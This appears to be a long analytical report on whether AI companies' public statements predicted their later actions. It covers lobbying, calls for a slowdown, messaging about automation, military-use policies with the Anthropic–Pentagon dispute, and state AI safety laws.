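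Leading the Future announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, but the second $25 million never arrived. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quotes a June message in which Brockman told staff he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible about the distraction. So pressure from employees seems to have affected the Brockmans' political spending, as it may have affected OpenAI's training pause.

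Anthropic gave its own money, which ties the company more closely to the cause. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), it gave millions on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. This limits what the money can do directly, but paying for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. The gift was also small for Anthropic, which Campaign Legal Center values at close to $1 trillion, since $20 million is about 0.002% of that. Offending politicians who oppose regulation may have been a bigger sacrifice than the money.

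Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest amount in a competitive general election, on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who also lost. These results are weak evidence of what either company will do next, though in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

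### Conditional calls to slow down

In mid-2026 the companies' leaders began to endorse a slowdown in AI development, a stronger measure than any of these bills. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing" and that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. OpenAI took a similar position within days. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has also backed slowing down if others do the same.

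In a letter published on 28 July, Pacing the Frontier, employees of several companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

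A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other companies combined, including xAI. The letter therefore shows little support among the developers whose refusal would give the others a reason not to slow down. The AI Daily Brief notes that people signed this letter as individuals, whereas companies had signed a recent letter in favour of open-weight models.

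None of these statements says exactly when anyone would have to slow down:

| Statement | What would trigger action | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI on a joint pause | Several well-resourced companies in several countries stop together, on verifiable terms | Not stated |
| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing; it asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible | Not stated |
| OpenAI on its own models, September 2026 | Going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk" | OpenAI |

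Only the last of these could lead a company to act by itself. OpenAI's training pause that summer shows that a company can slow down alone for a short time, despite the common argument that doing so is too risky for any company.

In early September, the lawmakers behind SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 tried to turn the general calls into a definite agreement. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, asks the leading companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let outsiders verify it. A few days later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support". As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have reached a joint pacing agreement.

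While nobody is organising a joint slowdown, a company that calls for one commits itself to very little. A company that wants to slow down can make the call, and so can one that expects the slowdown never to happen. Wiener's proposal gives each company a chance to show whether it means it, since joining negotiations or publishing the terms it would accept would require more than another endorsement.

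### Did past positions predict later ones?

One way to predict a company's position on a measure is to assume it will match the company's position on the previous one. Another is to rely on the company's general calls for regulation and predict that it will support binding rules every time. OpenAI's EU white paper and the positions in the table allow eight comparisons of these methods, five for OpenAI and three for Anthropic. Support for overriding state laws and OpenAI's 2025 request on SB 53 both count as opposition to binding rules.

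Assuming that a company would repeat its last position would have given the right prediction in seven of eight cases, compared with five for relying on its general calls for regulation. The two methods did equally well for Anthropic, so the difference comes entirely from OpenAI, whose earlier lobbying predicted its opposition to SB 1047 better than Altman's testimony did. Google and Meta were also consistent, as both lobbied to narrow the EU AI Act and later opposed SB 1047 and supported federal limits on state laws.

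The sample is small and its cases are hard to compare. SB 1047 was much tougher than SB 53, so a company that opposed the first and accepted the second may not have changed its views. OpenAI's account of its support for the three state laws is also retrospective, which makes it weaker evidence than a letter written while lawmakers were still deciding.

Past positions failed to predict only OpenAI's move towards supporting state laws, the change a forecaster would most have wanted to predict. OpenAI's stated reasons hinted at this move better than its record of opposition did. In OpenAI (2025), the company had warned against "a patchwork of state rules". Once California had passed SB 53, OpenAI had to comply with it anyway, and similar laws in other states would create something close to the uniform standard it wanted. Lehane now calls this approach "reverse federalism".

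The next test of OpenAI's support for regulation will come in Congress. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules before Congress adjourned, and expected to support bills that "materially" raise safety standards. If a bill that requires audits and sets penalties reaches a vote, OpenAI can no longer object that the rules should be federal. The amendments it requests will then show which binding duties it would accept.

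## Helping workers or replacing them

AI companies sometimes describe their products as assistants, which help a person do the work (augmentation), and sometimes as workers, which do the task themselves (automation). One product can do both. For example, an accountant can ask a chatbot to check a spreadsheet, which is augmentation, or to build it, which is automation.

Augmentation can still lead to fewer jobs. If AI lets each of ten accountants work 25% faster, eight can do what ten did before. Their employer might keep all ten and take on more clients, or it might stop replacing people who leave. Automation can also help workers, for example by taking over an accountant's dullest task. A company that calls its product a helper is therefore saying something about how people will use it, but little about how many people its customers will employ.

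### What companies tell the public, customers and investors

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology it was founded to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company with such systems could sell a substitute for most workers, though the definition describes an ability and not a plan to replace anyone. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year. The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI had told some investors it planned to charge $2,000 a month for an agent aimed at high-earning professionals and up to $20,000 a month for one doing doctoral-level research, prices that look reasonable only when compared with a salary.

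Microsoft calls its AI products "Copilot", which implies that they assist a human who remains in charge. But in February 2026 the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office professionals within 12 to 18 months.

Google has mostly described AI as helping workers. Sundar Pichai told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed it. In 2025 he said he expected to employ more engineers the following year. However, Google markets Gemini Enterprise to businesses partly as a way to build agents that automate workflows.

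Anthropic's messages differ the most from one another. On the home page for its research on AI use, Anthropic treats the question as one of preference, asking whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

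### Prices and tests

The way a company charges for AI gives some indication of whether it expects the AI to help workers or replace them. Microsoft launched its Copilot for office software at $30 per user per month, so it earns less if its customers employ fewer office workers. Anthropic charges software developers by the amount of work the AI does, as Microsoft does for some agents, so this revenue doesn't depend on how many people their customers employ. A switch from charging per user to charging for work done is probably better evidence that a company expects automation than a new slogan would be.

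In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of how well models do real professional tasks. Experts from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, based the 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best-scoring model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

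OpenAI presented GDPval as a way to see how AI could support people at work, and cautioned that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks. But GDPval measures automation, because the model produces the finished work alone. A test of augmentation would compare professionals using AI with professionals working without it. GDPval also doesn't show that a model could do a whole job, since the original version gave models full instructions and only one attempt, with no chance to ask a client questions.

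### How the Anthropic Economic Index counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how customers use its products. Its Economic Index, which began in February 2025, takes large samples of anonymised transcripts and has Claude classify them. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, describe five kinds of interaction:

| Kind | What happens | Counted as |
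|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

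These categories describe how people interact with Claude, which is only loosely related to what happens to their jobs. A request for Claude to explain a medieval war counts as augmentation, even though no worker is involved. In November 2025 only 46% of the chat conversations were for work.

Anthropic reports separately on Claude.ai, its chat service, and its API, which businesses and developers use to connect their own software to Claude.

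| Sample | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not reported |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | Lower, but no figure in the main text |

The remaining chat conversations fitted neither group. Augmentation also led in the second edition, in March 2025, so automation led only in the August sample.

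Even that result may depend on the model doing the classifying. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) had switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, according to a footnote in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. When they ran the August data through the older model, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%, so augmentation would probably still have been more common. For November, Anthropic switched models again, and the automated share fell by four points, the same as the gap between the two models on the August data. Anthropic suggests that new features such as memory encouraged people to collaborate more. That may be right, but the published figures can't separate the effect of those features from the effect of changing models.

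The API figures are even harder to interpret. API requests aren't linked to earlier ones, so Anthropic classifies each request and its response separately, even when they are part of a longer job. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) says that coding was moving from chat to "more automated workflows" in the API, but also that automation in the API had "decreased sharply". PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes this apparent contradiction to how the workflows are classified. This is plausible because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small requests that the Index labels as separate tasks.

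The latest edition, from June 2026, gives no overall split in its main text. Instead, Anthropic (2026) compares how much people delegate in different products, using a five-point scale for how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

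### What the augmentation message predicted

In February 2025 Anthropic announced that 57% of Claude use was augmentation and 43% was automation. The study behind the figures, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, drew on more than four million Claude.ai conversations and did not cover the API. A reader might have used the announcement to predict how people would use Claude a year later.

A reader who forecast 57% augmentation in chat for February 2026 would have been four points too high, but more accurate than someone who relied on the trend. Automation in chat rose from 41% to 49% between January and August 2025. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 56% for February, when the actual figure was 44%.

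The same reader would have been badly wrong about business use. A forecast that 43% of API use would be automated was 34 points too low in August 2025 and about 32 points too low in November. APIs let software call the model without a person typing, so a forecast based on that purpose would have been more accurate than one based on the announcement.

Anthropic's samples cannot show whether most use of Claude as a whole was augmentation, because they include a million records from each product regardless of its actual volume. At the November rates, half of all use would be automated if the API accounted for only one-sixth of it. This calculation is rough, since a conversation and a single API request are different units, but it shows that the chat figure establishes little about total use.

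#### Misleading message or unforeseen use?

Customers sometimes use a product in ways its maker didn't expect. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that experienced users might automate more, but in chat they automated less. According to *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an online summary of the March edition, people who had signed up at least six months earlier simply handed over a task in 29% of conversations, compared with 38% for newer users.

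Anthropic had reason to expect business automation. It had sold API access since 2023, and it launched Claude Code two weeks after the first Index, telling developers they could delegate substantial engineering tasks to it. It knew that an important part of its business was built for delegation when it published a figure that excluded that part.

But Anthropic itself disclosed the 77% automation figure in the first edition of the Index to include API data, and warned in its website summary that "major labor market implications could be on the horizon". The original announcement was accurate about chat but gave an incomplete picture of how Claude is used. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* extended the announcement's finding about one company's chat service to generative AI in general, and treated collaboration as oversight, which the Index doesn't measure.

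### OpenAI and Microsoft usage data

OpenAI's closest equivalent is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI staff and the economist David Deming. It classifies 49% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans as "asking" (for information or advice), 40% as "doing" (requests to produce something) and 11% as "expressing". Among work messages, "doing" rises to 56%. These categories don't match Anthropic's, because a person who requests a draft may then revise it many times. But in both datasets, people delegate more when working or building software than the overall figure for chat suggests.

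In a 2025 study of 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft researchers recorded what the user was trying to do separately from what the AI did. In 40% of conversations the two had no work activities in common, as when someone wants to fix a printer and the AI explains how. This supports calling that product a copilot in 2024, when the conversations took place, but it is weak evidence about the agents Microsoft has sold since.

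None of these companies lets outsiders check its full records, so the best independent evidence comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work. The distinction between automation and augmentation therefore seems to be of some use in understanding the effect on jobs, but the economists used Anthropic's Index to sort the occupations, so their evidence is only partly independent. Anthropic's own measure of job exposure gives augmented use half the weight of automated use, which implies that the company doesn't regard augmentation as harmless to employment.

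### The companies' own hiring

The companies also control their own staffing. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025 without attributing the cuts to AI. But Bloomberg reported that an executive had told staff AI saved the company over $500 million in its call centres the year before. Altman said in January 2026 that OpenAI would slow its hiring dramatically because it could do more with fewer people. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year.

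Anthropic has disclosed the most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents its employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and that of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the Anthropic study, adds that in an April survey about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

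Anthropic may have more junior staff than before despite these falling shares, because the company tripled in size. If its technical teams grew equally fast, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to 42 for every 100 technical employees at the start. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark explains the falling shares by saying that the "returns on intuition" are much greater than before, so the company wants people with long experience.

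Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and the study's framing, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that wants to impress investors gains from showing that its agents do most of the work. Outsiders can compare the hiring figures with job advertisements and employees' CVs, so those figures are harder to dismiss than the agent hours.

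Anthropic's economists report a similar pattern in *Working with AI* (2026). In 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, they heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. Because the companies are all Anthropic's customers, the interviews can't show how common this is elsewhere, but they suggest that a forecaster who watches only for layoffs could miss much of AI's effect on jobs.

### Warnings of job loss as advertising

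Critics say Amodei's warnings promote Anthropic's product, because an employer who believes AI can do a junior analyst's job has a reason to buy it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, including the forecast about jobs. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covered the January 2026 Index, noted that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors.

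A company that sincerely feared mass unemployment would give this warning, and so might one that only wanted attention. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the warning alone is weak evidence of which kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei also suggested taxing AI companies' revenue to help displaced workers. The tax would cost Anthropic money if it became law, but suggesting it required as little sacrifice as Altman's call for a licensing agency.

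Anthropic publishes research that makes its chief executive's forecast look less certain, which is the better evidence of sincerity. Its *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030 and finds that unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth, and that knowledge workers suffer only if growth is faster than any in economic history. If the forecast were only advertising, Anthropic would have little reason to publish these findings, although modest findings about job losses also reassure customers who don't want to alarm their staff.

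A commentator in *The Entry Point Is Closing* reconciles Amodei's claims with his researchers' findings by saying that he is predicting and they are measuring. The researchers found a 14% slowdown in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into occupations exposed to AI, which they described as barely statistically significant. This result is consistent with the start of what Amodei described, but also with a much milder effect.

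Anthropic's hiring has moved in the direction he predicted, but because he runs the company, this is weak support for a forecast about the whole economy. That forecast can't be scored yet because its range extends to May 2030. Suleyman's forecast comes due first, in August 2027, but it will be hard to score unless someone defines beforehand what it means to fully automate a task.

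## Limits on military use

Anyone can compare a company's ban on military use with the contracts it later signs, whereas forecasts about jobs may take years to check. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each dropped or relaxed such a ban. A year later, Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and the government tried to bar it from all federal work.

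### How four companies opened up to the military

Google made its promise after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It did not renew its Maven contract, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), and published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons. The list did not rule out all military work, and in 2022 Google won a share of a large Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

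Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The list had ruled out technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google now promises due diligence to "align with" those principles, users' goals and social responsibility, according to *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025). *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that "democracies should lead in AI development".

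OpenAI changed its policy more quietly. Until 10 January 2024 it banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had removed the second ban. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and hoped to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". Some national security work had begun before the policy changed. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed this.

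Meta's policy for Llama 3 banned uses related to "Meta's" listed categories of military, warfare and espionage.

In November 2024 Meta nonetheless opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and said Scale AI was already adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. Yet Meta repeated its general ban on military use in its 2025 policy for Llama 4, so anyone who read only the policy would have thought armies could not use the model.

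Anthropic kept its general policy too, but in mid-2024 it began making exceptions for selected government agencies. The exceptions grew, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

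| Company | Old wording | New wording | First known deals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | January 2024: no harming people, for example by developing or using weapons | Partnership with the arms maker Anduril, December 2024; Pentagon contract, June 2025 |
| Anthropic | No exceptions for governments | Mid-2024: selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | Supply through Palantir, November 2024; Pentagon agreement, July 2025 |
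| Meta | No military or warfare uses of Llama | November 2024: American defence users exempt, general ban unchanged | Contractors already at work when Meta announced the exemption |
| Google | No weapons, or surveillance that breaks international norms | February 2025: due diligence in place of the list | Pentagon AI contract, July 2025 |

### Did the new wording give warning?

OpenAI's policy change gave advance warning of its military work, coming almost 11 months before the Anduril partnership and 17 months before its Pentagon contract. Within about a week of the change, Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* pointed out that the narrower rule could let OpenAI into the lucrative defence market. Google revised its policy five months before its Pentagon AI contract, and Anthropic made its first exceptions about five months before its deal with Palantir. Meta gave no useful warning,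 because it announced its exemption when its partners had already started.

In these cases, three changes of wording were followed by contracts, one change of conduct had no earlier change of wording, and no company relaxed its ban and then stayed out of military work. xAI weakens the evidence that wording predicts conduct, because it had no well-known ban to remove and still won a Pentagon contract in the same month as Google and Anthropic. Someone who predicted that every leading American developer would end up working for the military would have been right without reading any policies, so the wording mainly helped to predict when this would happen.

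### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude as a condition of joining its GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

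Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the requested access.

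The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same day, the official who had written the case for the designation emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

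Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.
- In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

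The laws define the risk differently. The one Lin applied covers an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or maliciously add functions to it. The law in the Washington case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that motive was irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge thought "manipulate" required deception and the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

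The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply, but Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

#### What the refusal cost

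Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department cancelled its contracts with the company. But government lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and she attributed this to her injunction. The agreement's formal status is therefore unclear.

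The larger threat was to Anthropic's other business. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had a legal interest in giving a high estimate, and the injunction prevented much of the loss. In April, the D.C. Circuit described the risk as "relatively contained".

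### Why keeping a limit is better evidence than announcing one

Publishing a limit is easy while no customer objects to it. Once a customer threatens to leave, a company that doesn't care about the limit has good reason to drop it. In a hypothetical example, half of all AI companies are firm, meaning they would keep a limit on military use through a serious loss. If 90% of the firm companies and 80% of the others publish a limit, publication raises the chance that a company is firm only from 50% to 53%. If 80% of the firm companies but only 10% of the others would refuse a customer's ultimatum to drop the limit, a refusal raises that chance from 50% to 89%.

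Anthropic knew about the threatened penalty two days before it refused. It may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since he had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and talks were continuing. If so, the refusal is weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment to its limits. But the company does not appear to have dropped either limit in the months after the government imposed the penalty.

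The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit concluded that it was for refusing a contract term. Lin concluded that it was punishment for the company's public criticism, which would mean that Anthropic could have kept its limits with less harm to itself by staying quiet. Either way, Anthropic refused after Hegseth had told it that refusal would bring the designation.

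Amodei had also made it harder to give in by calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a widely read essay that January. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have meant retreating in front of employees and customers who had chosen Anthropic for its principles, which is how tying one's hands with a public commitment is supposed to work. Amodei's repeated statements about these two limits were a better guide to Anthropic's decision than the other companies' abandoned bans or Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February 2026, either of which alone would probably have led a forecaster to expect it to accept the terms.

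### Firm limits can be narrow

Anthropic's limits were firm, in that the company was willing to give up a lot to keep them, but narrow, in that they ruled out few uses. They permitted offensive cyber operations, surveillance of foreigners where Anthropic's other terms allowed it, and help with choosing targets as long as a person made the final decision. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also banned "lethal" and "kinetic" uses, but the court record describes only the two narrower limits.

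Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits on military use. Lin found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a deployed model. Anthropic's position was also not entirely firm, according to the Pentagon official Emil Michael, who said the company had offered in December 2025 to consider, in real time, requests to cross one of the limits.

Amodei's reasons suggest that the limit on domestic surveillance will outlast the one on autonomous weapons. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, and that objection will weaken as models improve. Better models won't resolve his concern about surveillance, which was that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

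#### The school strike in Iran

The war with Iran showed the practical effect of narrow limits. On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Claude was still in military use because the order allowed a six-month phase-out. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a platform that includes Claude, to help generate possible targets. By 6 April, American forces had struck 13,000 targets.

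Nobody has established publicly whether Claude played any part in the strike on the school. Other details come from news reports citing officials or unnamed sources:

- The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Central Command used Claude for target identification in the Iran campaign, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*.
- The *New York Times* reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*.
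- American officials thought it unlikely that AI was to blame, according to a journalist on Science Friday, also citing the *New York Times*.

In June Amodei told Bloomberg that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". He also said, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that he could not know whether the principle had been obeyed without knowing how the military had used the model. Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic's policies permit helping with targeting, which he could know. But he went further by saying he thought the principle "was obeyed here".

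Critics also question how meaningful a human decision is at such speed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that the decision could become a "rubber stamp". Amodei defended the military's use of AI, arguing that a stronger United States deters wars, and said that military decision-makers had to keep control of policy. His position is consistent with Anthropic's written limits, but someone who had heard only that Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon might not have predicted it.

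### What rivals did

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. Sam Altman said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company. If the Pentagon applied Hegseth's January order to OpenAI, the agreement also had to permit any lawful use, so its limits may add little to what the law already requires.

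Google and xAI also had government contracts, and neither appears to have publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who "have never raised" such concerns. He was bargaining at the time, so his claim is weak evidence of what those suppliers had said in private. According to DW, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute, so Google and xAI may also have had less reason to object. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

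## Statements that carry legal liability

A company that abandons a voluntary limit, such as a ban on military use, usually risks only its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, however, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking safety rules they wrote themselves. Other laws can punish a company for misleading its customers or investors about safety, even if the statement was voluntary. This liability makes false claims more expensive, but a company can avoid it by promising less.

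### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing and the company's own use of its models. The law lets each company decide how strict its framework is.

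A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to follow its own framework;
- releases a new frontier model without publishing summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, in a system card or elsewhere;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith;
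- fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. A company may still weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, a problem this publication requirement addresses.

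| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same | Signatories write and follow a safety framework and report on their models to EU regulators |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
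| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

New York originally set much higher fines, of $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final act also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

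Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Fines under the Act can be far larger than the American ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million under the Act, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

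These laws also make the fact that a company has published a framework less useful for telling companies apart. Publication was a modest sign of a safer company when it was voluntary, but once every large developer has to publish a framework, forecasters have to look at what each one requires.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions, and later rated Astra as Critical under it.

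| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | The same, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and other forms of loss of control |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
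| Levels of danger | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, but none yet for manipulation |
| Consequences | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

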